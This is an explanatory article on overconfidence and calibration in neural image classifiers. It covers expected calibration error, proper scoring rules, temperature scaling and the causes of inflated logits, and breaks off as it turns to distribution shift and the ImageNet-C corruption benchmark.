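# Overconfidence in Neural Image Classifiers and How It Changes Under Distribution Shift

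## What does it mean for a classifier to be overconfident?

A neural image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "melanoma", and outputs a probability with it. The classifier is overconfident when these probabilities are higher than the rate at which its answers are correct, for example when it assigns 95% to each answer in a batch and only 85% of them are correct. Underconfidence is the opposite error. Both are errors of calibration, which weather forecasters studied long before machine learning existed. Interest among neural network researchers grew rapidly after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), that the accurate deep networks of the time produced poorly calibrated probabilities. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 major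 calibration metrics, but most of the evidence on image classifiers relies on a handful of them.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ raw scores, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any real number, and a larger one counts in favour of its class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

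$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The results are all positive and sum to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and an image produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier answers "cat" with confidence 0.84. Doubling every logit, to 8, 4 and 2, leaves the answer unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98. The scale of the logits can therefore change confidence substantially without affecting accuracy, which is how the two come to differ. Temperature scaling uses this property to correct confidence by dividing all logits by one fitted number. The probabilities sum to one whatever the logits are, so checking whether answers with confidence 0.84 are correct 84% of the time requires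 labelled images.

### Calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Put more simply, P(correct | confidence = p) = p: of the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% are right.

Overconfidence is a property of groups of predictions. A single answer is either right or wrong, so, as Lane points out, its confidence can match the outcome exactly only at zero or one. One mistake at confidence 0.99 doesn't prove overconfidence, because a calibrated network gets about one in a hundred such answers wrong. Ten mistakes in a hundred such answers would be strong evidence of it. Weather forecasts also have to be judged in groups. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts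 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so forecasts in that range were a little too low.

The probability in the definition is also taken over a particular distribution of images and labels, so a network can be calibrated on one distribution but not on another.

The definition covers only the top class. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that this is much weaker than requiring the whole list of probabilities to match the true frequencies. A skin classifier could be right 70% of the time when it predicts "benign mole" at 0.70 and still split the remaining 0.30 badly between melanoma and harmless conditions, which may be what matters to a doctor. Even so, most work on image classifiers uses the top-class definition, partly because it is simple and partly because the usual decision is whether to accept the top answer.

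### Handing over the doubtful cases

Overconfidence matters in practice mainly because a network's confidence is used to decide whether to rely on its prediction. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether an obstacle lies ahead. In medicine, a doctor should take over when a diagnosis network's confidence is low.

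Breast screening in Germany already uses a cautious form of this arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on software that tags the clearest negative examinations as normal, raises an alert on highly suspicious ones and leaves the rest to the radiologists' judgement. It tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read the tagged examinations, and 45 of them led to a confirmed cancer. A clinic that stopped reading them would depend on errors being as rare among the clearest cases as the software's scores imply.

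How confident is confident enough? The standard answer compares costs. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, set it out for a classifier that predicts dangerously warm river water for salmon (their inputs are weather and flow data, not images, but the arithmetic is the same). If the reviewer never errs, a case should go to review whenever

$$P(\text{error}) \times \text{cost of the error} > \text{cost of a review}$$

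In one scenario, missing a warm day is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, so a prediction of "safe" needs review once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. A false alarm is only as bad as three reviews, so a warning doesn't need review until its chance of being wrong exceeds 33%.

Suppose an error costs as much as 100 reviews, and a rule accepts a prediction without review when its expected cost is less than that of one review. An overconfident network assigns 0.995 confidence to a set of predictions, but only 95% of them are right. The rule accepts them because their expected cost, calculated from the network's confidence, is half a review per case. The true expected cost is five reviews. This can happen even if the network ranks its cases perfectly from safest to most doubtful. Yu and colleagues note that a miscalibrated estimate can still produce the wrong review rate, because the rule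 compares the probability itself with a fixed threshold.

Reviewing a fixed share of cases tolerates overconfidence better, since it uses only the ranking of cases by confidence. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, a 2026 study of skin lesions, reports that setting aside the 10% most uncertain cases raised accuracy on the rest from 89.7% to 93.2%, though some confident mistakes remained. But choosing a sensible share still requires knowing how often the remaining answers are wrong.

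Underconfidence also causes problems. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) observe in *Two Sides of Miscalibration* that an underconfident model puts more correct predictions below the threshold, so human experts have to check more cases unnecessarily. This is usually less harmful than letting errors through, but it can defeat the purpose of the system where experts are scarce.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

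Confidence varies continuously, so few images share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore check calibration by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points fall on the diagonal where the classifier is perfectly calibrated, below it where the classifier is overconfident, and above it where the classifier is underconfident.

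Each point in a reliability diagram should sit at the average confidence of its bin. Silva Filho and colleagues show that placing it at the bin's midpoint can shift it by up to half a bin's width and make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. The basic diagram also omits how many images each bin contains. A large gap between confidence and accuracy may be based on a dozen images out of ten thousand, so many papers print a histogram of confidences beside the diagram.

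Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. For $n$ images in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of images in a bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that the network classified correctly, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Each bin contributes the absolute gap between its accuracy and its average confidence, weighted by its share of the images. Zero is the best value, although the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

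Take 1,000 test images. The network gives 600 of them confidence 0.95 and gets 85% of those right. It gives the other 400 confidence 0.65 and gets 60% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

Average confidence is 0.83 and average accuracy is 0.75. Because the network is overconfident in both bins, the difference between the two averages equals the ECE.

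Now raise the accuracy at confidence 0.65 from 0.60 to 0.80 and leave everything else alone. Average accuracy climbs to 0.83, exactly the average confidence, and anyone who compared only the averages would pronounce the network calibrated. Yet the ECE has gone up:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.12$$

The network is still overconfident at 0.95 and has become underconfident at 0.65. These two errors cancel in the difference of averages but add in the ECE, which uses the absolute value of each gap. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a network that is underconfident everywhere can have exactly the same ECE as the original overconfident one, as in the last row of the table.

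| Network | Accuracy at 0.95 (600 images) | Accuracy at 0.65 (400 images) | Average confidence | Average accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident in both bins | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.75 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| Overconfident at 0.95, underconfident at 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Underconfident in both bins | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

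A system might accept every answer with confidence above 0.90 and send the rest to a person. With the network in the middle row, it would accept 600 answers, of which 90 are wrong, though their confidence implies only 30 errors. The person would receive the other 400, of which the network got 320 right, though its confidence implies only 260. Average confidence equals average accuracy, so comparing the two reveals neither problem, and the ECE of 0.12 doesn't show whether the network is overconfident, underconfident or both.

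Reporting a signed gap alongside the ECE shows whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident overall. Ao and colleagues use a "miscalibration score", which is the ECE formula with confidence minus accuracy in place of the absolute difference. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Lane defines the quantity with the opposite sign and notes that if its size is smaller than the ECE, the classifier is overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found several recent image models underconfident on ordinary test images, so a high ECE is no longer good grounds for suspecting overconfidence.

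### Scores that also reward accuracy

Papers on calibration usually print two further numbers. Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. With $p_{i,y_i}$ for the probability that the network gives to the true class of image $i$,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,y_i}$$

The Brier score, which also comes from weather forecasting, is the squared distance between the list of predicted probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for every other:

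$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Lower is better for both. In this form the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, but *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) divides it by the number of classes, which makes the values a thousand times smaller on a problem with a thousand classes. Comparing Brier scores across papers therefore requires checking which formula each paper uses.

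The two scores penalize confident mistakes differently. Suppose the animal in the cat example is really a fox. With the original logits, the NLL for this image is 3.17 and the Brier score is 1.64. Doubling the logits raises the NLL to 6.02 but the Brier score only to 1.96, close to its maximum. NLL has no maximum, so a few very confident errors or mislabeled images can dominate the average.

NLL and the Brier score are "proper scoring rules", which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. ECE is not, and even a useless classifier can get a perfect value. For example, if there are ten equally common classes and a network outputs 0.10 for each of them on every image, its confidence and accuracy are both 0.10, so its ECE is zero. A second network that is right 90% of the time, always at confidence 0.90, also has an ECE of zero. If the second network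 spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the other nine classes, and its mistakes also fall evenly over those classes, its Brier score is 0.19, compared with 0.90 for the useless network, and its NLL is 0.54, compared with 2.30.

That is a strength if one wants a single measure of quality, and a nuisance if one wants to know about calibration. *Calibration in Context* (2026) gives the general identity:

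$$\text{average score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Discrimination is the improvement in the score from telling the classes apart, and uncertainty is the score from always predicting the overall class frequencies. In a small example of ten cases, Silva Filho and colleagues split a Brier score of 0.71 into 0.19 for miscalibration and 0.52 for everything else. Perfect recalibration would remove only the 0.19. A new training method that lowers the Brier score or the NLL may therefore have improved the network's answers without reducing its overconfidence.

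### Which images?

Calibration depends on the source of the images, so a calibration figure means little unless the reader knows the test set. Three datasets recur throughout the literature. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of the images for testing. CIFAR-100, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton describe in *CIFAR-100 (Canadian Institute for Advanced Research)*, is the same kind of collection with 100 classes of 600 images each. ImageNet is far larger. Most researchers use the version from the annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This version has 1,000 classes and over a million training images from the web.

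The simplest test for overconfidence uses in-distribution images, which come from the same source as the training images but weren't used in training. For a CIFAR-10 network, these are the 10,000 official test images.

Shifted images still show the known classes, but they look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In the terms of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), the input distribution $P(X)$ changes while the relation of labels to inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Accuracy and ECE remain meaningful because every image still has a correct label among the known classes. Accuracy usually falls, and confidence must fall with it for the network to stay calibrated. If fog cuts accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60, average confidence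 must also drop to 0.60.

When an image belongs to a class that was not in the training data, every label the classifier can give is wrong. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Because accuracy is always zero on such images, calibration in the usual sense doesn't apply, so they plotted the distribution of confidence and checked whether the values were low.

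The common label "out-of-distribution" doesn't always distinguish shifted images of known classes from images of unknown classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* applies it to both, whereas *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, counts the shifted images as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier ought to handle them. A blurred photograph of a cat can therefore be in or out of distribution, depending on the paper. High confidence may be justified for that cat, but it never is for a house number, which belongs to none of the classes a CIFAR-10 network is trained on. Softmax must still distribute a total probability of one among those ten classes, so the lowest confidence the network can output is 0.10, when all ten are equally probable.

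## Why did deep networks become overconfident on ordinary test images?

Neural networks have not always needed recalibration. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten kinds of classifier on eight two-class problems, including medical data and a particle accelerator problem. They trained each model on 4,000 cases and drew reliability diagrams from thousands of others. The neural networks' points followed the diagonal closely, and Platt scaling, which passes a classifier's raw score through a fitted S-shaped curve, made their predictions slightly worse. Boosted trees and support vector machines did need recalibration because they gave too few predictions near 0 and 1.

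The diagrams make the networks look slightly better calibrated than was typical, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained many variants for each problem and plotted the best calibrated one. But when they chose models by validation score instead, recalibration again did not help the networks.

Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that newer image classifiers were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100 they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with ResNet-110, a 110-layer network whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers. ResNet-110 had a lower test error than LeNet (27.8% against 44.9%) but a higher expected calibration error (16.53% against 4.85%). Another of the newer networks, a Wide ResNet, averaged 87% confidence but was right 72% of the time.

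LeNet, an older design, stayed fairly well calibrated on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the harder task, with a hundred classes instead of the two in the 2005 problems, does not alone explain why newer networks are overconfident. The difference between LeNet and the newer networks is smaller on CIFAR-10, where LeNet's ECE was 3.02% and the four newer networks ranged from 3.28% to 4.60%.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

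LeNet and ResNet-110 differ in too many ways for comparing them to reveal a cause, so Guo and colleagues varied four features separately. Using ResNets on CIFAR-100, they first added layers while keeping 64 convolutional filters per layer, then added filters while keeping the depth at 14 layers. The smallest networks were already somewhat miscalibrated, and ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, even where the extra capacity reduced classification error.

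Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network over each batch of training images, makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, at both high and low learning rates. Guo and colleagues found it hard to say exactly how batch normalisation affects the final predictions.

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Its use had been declining, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used a tenth as much as earlier ones. On ResNet-110, ECE fell as weight decay increased and kept falling well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone would therefore have left the model less well calibrated than it could have been.

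Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality". Changing one feature at a time gives better evidence than comparing published models. But a deeper network also fits its training images more easily and may produce larger logits, and these experiments don't separate the two effects.

### Why the logits keep growing

The explanation that Guo and colleagues favour starts with the training loss. In terms of the logits, the NLL of one image with true class $y$ is

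$$L = -z_y + \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

and its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1 from finite logits, so with a hard label this gradient never reaches zero.

Suppose an image has logits (4, 1, 0) and its true class is the first. The probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network already classifies it correctly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). Gradient descent therefore raises the first logit and lowers the other two, which increases the network's confidence without changing its answer. Doubling all three logits would cut the loss from 0.066 to 0.003.

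Doubling the logits raises the loss when the prediction is wrong, as it did for the misclassified fox earlier. If this image belonged to the second class, its loss would rise by 2.94, enough to cancel the gain on about 47 correct images. Larger logits therefore keep lowering the average loss on a training set that the network classifies almost perfectly, but they would raise it considerably on the CIFAR-100 test set, where ResNet-110 gets more than one image in four wrong.

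Only the differences between logits matter here. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) writes confidence as

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat{y}} e^{-\Delta_j}}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the margin by which the predicted class $\hat{y}$ beats class $j$. Confidence rises with every margin. Larger margins don't have to harm calibration, since accuracy may rise too, but they widen the gap in a bin that is already overconfident if its accuracy stays put.

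The loss sets no limit to this growth. If a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, its weight vector keeps growing during gradient descent while the vector's direction settles. The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier applied to the features that earlier layers compute. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) therefore offers a simple explanation of overconfidence: once those features separate the classes, the last layer's weights become very large and inflate the probabilities.

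Guo and colleagues show the process in a single training run of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, and test error and test negative log-likelihood (NLL) both dropped immediately. NLL then rose while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

Test negative log-likelihood (NLL) can rise while test error falls because NLL penalises confident mistakes more heavily than uncertain ones. If 29 of 100 images are misclassified at an average loss of 3, they contribute 87 to the total loss. If the number of mistakes falls to 27 but their average loss rises to 4, they contribute 108. In the training run reported in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), test NLL began to rise after epoch 150. The rise came entirely from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling.

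*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a paper on language models, attributes to habit the different points at which developers of language models and image classifiers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Those who train image classifiers usually care about the error rate, which may still be improving when test loss starts to rise, so they continue training.

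### Temperature scaling

If the trouble is mainly that the logits are too large, temperature scaling should fix most of it. It replaces the logits $z_{ik}$ of image $i$ with $z_{ik}/T$, and Guo and colleagues choose the temperature $T$ that minimises NLL on held-out labelled images. Writing $\lambda$ for $1/T$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\lambda) = \sum_i \left[ -\lambda z_{i,y_i} + \ln \sum_k e^{\lambda z_{ik}} \right]$$

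Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k z_{ik}\, q_{ik}$$

where $q_{ik}$ are the probabilities after scaling. The left side adds up the logits of the true classes. The right side is what that sum would be, on average, if the labels followed the network's probabilities. When the right side is too large at $T = 1$, the network expects the high-logit classes to be true more often than they are, and the best $T$ is above 1.

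Guo and colleagues also derive the method from the other end. Suppose one keeps only this equation and otherwise wants the probabilities to be as spread out as possible, in the sense of having the greatest entropy, $-\sum q \ln q$. Attaching a multiplier $\lambda$ to the equation, and a multiplier $\beta_i$ to the requirement that each image's probabilities sum to one, gives the condition

$$-\ln q_{ik} - 1 + \lambda z_{ik} + \beta_i = 0$$

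So $q_{ik}$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda z_{ik}}$, and making the probabilities sum to one yields softmax with temperature $T = 1/\lambda$.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, so it cannot change the predicted class. The division keeps the logits in the same order, and softmax preserves that order because it exponentiates each one and divides by a shared total. With the logits (4, 1, 0), confidence is 0.94 at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ the logits become (2, 0.5, 0) and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, so the first class is still predicted, with lower confidence. A very high temperature would push all three probabilities towards one third, and a temperature close to zero would push the confidence towards 1.

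However, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. At $T = 1$, an image with logits (10, 9, 0) gets confidence 0.73 and one with logits (2, 0, 0) gets 0.79. At $T = 2$, they get 0.62 and 0.58. A system that sends its least confident cases to a person may therefore select different cases after scaling.

The images used to fit $T$ must be held out from training. If a network classifies every training image correctly, lowering $T$ always reduces the training loss, so fitting on those images would push $T$ towards zero and make the overconfidence worse. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images come from the same distribution as the test images, and a temperature that works on ordinary images can fail on shifted ones.

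On ordinary test images the method worked very well. This table gives some of their results.

| Network | Dataset | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 22.57% | 6.28% | 1.99% |
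| ResNet-152 (stochastic depth) | SVHN house numbers | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.17% |

For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, scaling the logits also cut the test NLL from 1.50 to 1.04 without changing any image's predicted class, so almost a third of the network's loss came from the size of its logits.

More flexible corrections did no better. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier, and the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. Matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 numbers for 100 classes, overfitted the held-out images and left ResNet-110 with an ECE of 25.49%. These results suggest one overall error of scale, as does the finding that the best temperature rose steadily during training.

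*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why one number can be enough to correct calibration. It analyses a linear classifier for two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. The length of the weight vector determines the classifier's confidence, and the vector's alignment with the ideal one determines its accuracy. Calibration requires confidence and accuracy to match. If the classifier does better than chance, multiplying the weight vector by the right number makes them match exactly. Real logits need not follow this model, which may be why a little ECE remains in the table.

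Guo and colleagues described their network as gaining accuracy by giving up good probabilities. Berta and colleagues show that a developer can avoid this trade-off. They split the validation loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. The two errors were lowest at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimised neither. They instead apply temperature scaling after every epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest loss after scaling. In repeated runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this gave a lower final test loss than choosing the epoch by its unscaled loss and applying temperature scaling afterwards.

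### Overconfidence without a large network

The usual explanation, as Lane summarises it, is that modern networks are large enough to memorise their training data and then maximise their confidence. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) shows that this explanation is incomplete. The paper studies logistic regression, a two-class classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. It uses a favourable setting, in which the labels come from a logistic model with true weights $w_*$, and there are many more examples, $n$, than inputs, $d$, so the classifier cannot memorise the examples.

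It is overconfident anyway. When $n$ and $d$ are both large and $d/n$ is small, the true probability falls short of every predicted $p$ between 0.5 and 1 by roughly a constant times $d/n$. The reason is that the fitted weights $\hat{w}$ pick up some chance patterns in the sample and so point in a slightly wrong direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\hat{w}$ and $w_*$, and $Z$ is a standard normal variable, the true probability behind a prediction $p$ is

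$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(a\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + bZ\right)\right], \quad a = \frac{\|w_*\|\cos\theta}{\|\hat{w}\|}, \quad b = \|w_*\|\sin\theta$$

The factor $a$ is below 1, so the true evidence for the answer is weaker than the classifier's score. If $a$ were 0.8 and $b$ were negligible, predictions made with 0.90 confidence would be right 85% of the time. The random term pulls the true probability further towards one half.

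Bai and colleagues ran simulations with 100 inputs and between 400 and 10,000 examples. They found overconfidence at every sample size, and it was greater with fewer examples. Logistic regression on 25,000 images from five CIFAR-10 classes was also overconfident. They also proved that whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the shape of the sigmoid. When they replaced the sigmoid with a specially designed function, the model was underconfident, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

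Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found logistic regression well calibrated in 2005, which seems to conflict with this theory. But the theory predicts only a small gap for most of their problems, which had between 16 and about 120 inputs for 4,000 examples. The theorem also covers only training without a penalty on the weights, and it doesn't show how much of a deep network's overconfidence arises this way.

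Memorisation still contributes to overconfidence, and so does the length of training. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study logistic regression with more parameters than examples and noisy labels. Gradient descent can then fit every label, including those flipped by noise. They prove that if training stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and the model becomes badly overconfident. Its expected test loss goes to infinity, and its calibration error stays above a positive constant.

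The right stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the result can't be used to choose when to stop training. But it helps explain the effect of weight decay. Wu and colleagues show that stopping after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ gives weights similar to those from full training with a squared penalty of strength $1/(\eta t)$. The two weight vectors differ in length by a factor of at most about 3.4 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Training for longer is therefore a little like using less weight decay.

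### Calibrated on the training images

A network that classifies all its training images correctly with confidence near 1 is well calibrated on those images. It becomes overconfident when it is almost as confident about test images, of which it gets many wrong. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, build their account on this difference. They start from the inequality

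$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + \left|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\right|$$

and make two empirical claims. Training ECE is close to zero in most settings, even early on, when the network still makes many mistakes on its training images. And the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test and training error.

To test this, they used CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10, which let them vary the amount of training data without running out of images. In one experiment, they trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 10,000 images of cars and trucks. After 608 batches, its test error was still high but its calibration was good. By batch 992, it gave most test images a confidence of 0.9 or more. By batch 4,032, its training error and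 training ECE were approaching zero, and its test ECE had risen close to its test error.

Carrell and colleagues also trained networks that saw new images in every epoch and so had nothing to memorise. The test ECE of these networks stayed at or below about 0.05. Both claims held for several architectures, including ResNets, transformers and older convolutional networks, and for a ten-class version of the task. This suggests that architecture affects calibration partly by changing how closely a network fits a limited training set, which is a reason to expect different calibration from newer models trained on far larger collections.

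A classifier that is overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE higher than its test error, and one that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its test error. A low ECE can therefore partly reflect a low error rate. On the house numbers of SVHN, the network's ECE was 0.44% and its error was 1.98%, so its ECE was 22% of its error. The same ratio was 28% for DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, where the ECE was 6.28%. It was 59% for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and 74% on CIFAR-10, but only 11% for LeNet on CIFAR-100. SVHN had almost 600,000 training images for ten digits, so the network made few mistakes about which it could be overconfident.

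The gap in error doesn't fully explain the overconfidence, though. Carrell and colleagues claim only an upper bound, and they acknowledge that it doesn't hold universally. In the experiments on depth and width, larger networks often made fewer test errors but had a higher ECE, so they were closer to the bound even though it was lower. How close a network comes to the bound depends on how large its logits have become by the end of training.

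Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, connect the two accounts through the margin of the true class, $m = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$, which is negative whenever the network is wrong. They prove that once a network with $K$ classes gets every training image right,

$$\frac{1}{K} Q \le \text{training ECE} \le (K-1)\, Q$$

where $Q$ is the average of $e^{-m}$ over the training images. With ten classes and a margin of 10 on every image, training ECE could be at most about 0.0004. Growing margins therefore force training ECE towards zero. On the test set some margins are negative, and training exerts no direct pressure to correct them. The margin between the network's chosen class and the runner-up can grow on those images too, which makes the mistakes more confident.

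The training algorithm strongly affects overconfidence. In small networks on CIFAR-10, Morosini and colleagues found that Muon, a recent optimiser, produced unusually large training margins. Training ECE fell almost to zero, but test ECE stayed high. They then added penalties for margins that shrink sharply when the image changes slightly. For a ResNet-20 trained with Muon, test ECE fell from 6.5% to 1.9% while accuracy rose by 1.4 points, too little to explain the drop in ECE. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, ECE fell from 8.1% to 5.6%, but accuracy rose by 4.9 points, which could explain the whole drop.

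A more direct test is to limit the growth of the weights. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, removes the part of each update that points along the current weights, so training can change the weights' direction but has less scope to increase their length. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, this matched the accuracy of ordinary training and gave lower test loss and less overconfidence. Hedges proves that a simplified version of the method settles where the loss could be reduced further only by scaling up the confidence, not by finding a better decision boundary. Limiting the growth of the logits did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, which suggests that inflated logits are not merely a by-product of good accuracy.

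These experiments are small, and nobody has shown how much each factor contributes in a large network. A 2025 recalibration paper, *h-calibration*, still describes the link between overconfidence and overfitting as hypothesised or observed, not as established causation.

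## What happens to confidence when the images shift?

The calibration errors in the last section were measured on test images that resemble the training images. A network in use may receive images taken through a frosted lens, with a cheaper camera or on another continent. Such changes tend to lower accuracy. In the networks that researchers tested around 2019, confidence usually fell too little to match the drop in accuracy, and correcting confidence beforehand on unshifted images solved only part of the problem.

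### Corrupting the ImageNet test images

Measuring calibration on shifted images requires labels, and the easiest way to get them is to damage photographs that are already labeled. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) turned this approach into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, which most researchers use as a test set.

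| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type has five severities, so ImageNet-C contains 75 damaged versions of the validation set. The damage ranges from barely visible to so severe that it can nearly obliterate the object. Where possible, the programs vary the corruption between images, so each photograph gets a different pattern of fog, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a CIFAR-10 version and supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation) for tuning methods without using the 15 test types. They discourage training on the test corruptions, since testing a network on corruptions it has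 already seen would reveal little about how it handles unforeseen changes.

Their own results concern accuracy. For each corruption they divide a network's error by that of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and average the ratios. On clean images a ResNet-50 had an error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. On corrupted images the average ratio was 77%. Corruption increased the ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's. Newer architectures had become much more accurate on clean photographs without becoming more resistant to corruption.

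### Calibration on the corrupted images

To test confidence under these corruptions, Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, without any of the corruptions. They then tested both models on 16 corruption types at five intensities, or 80 shifted versions of each test set.

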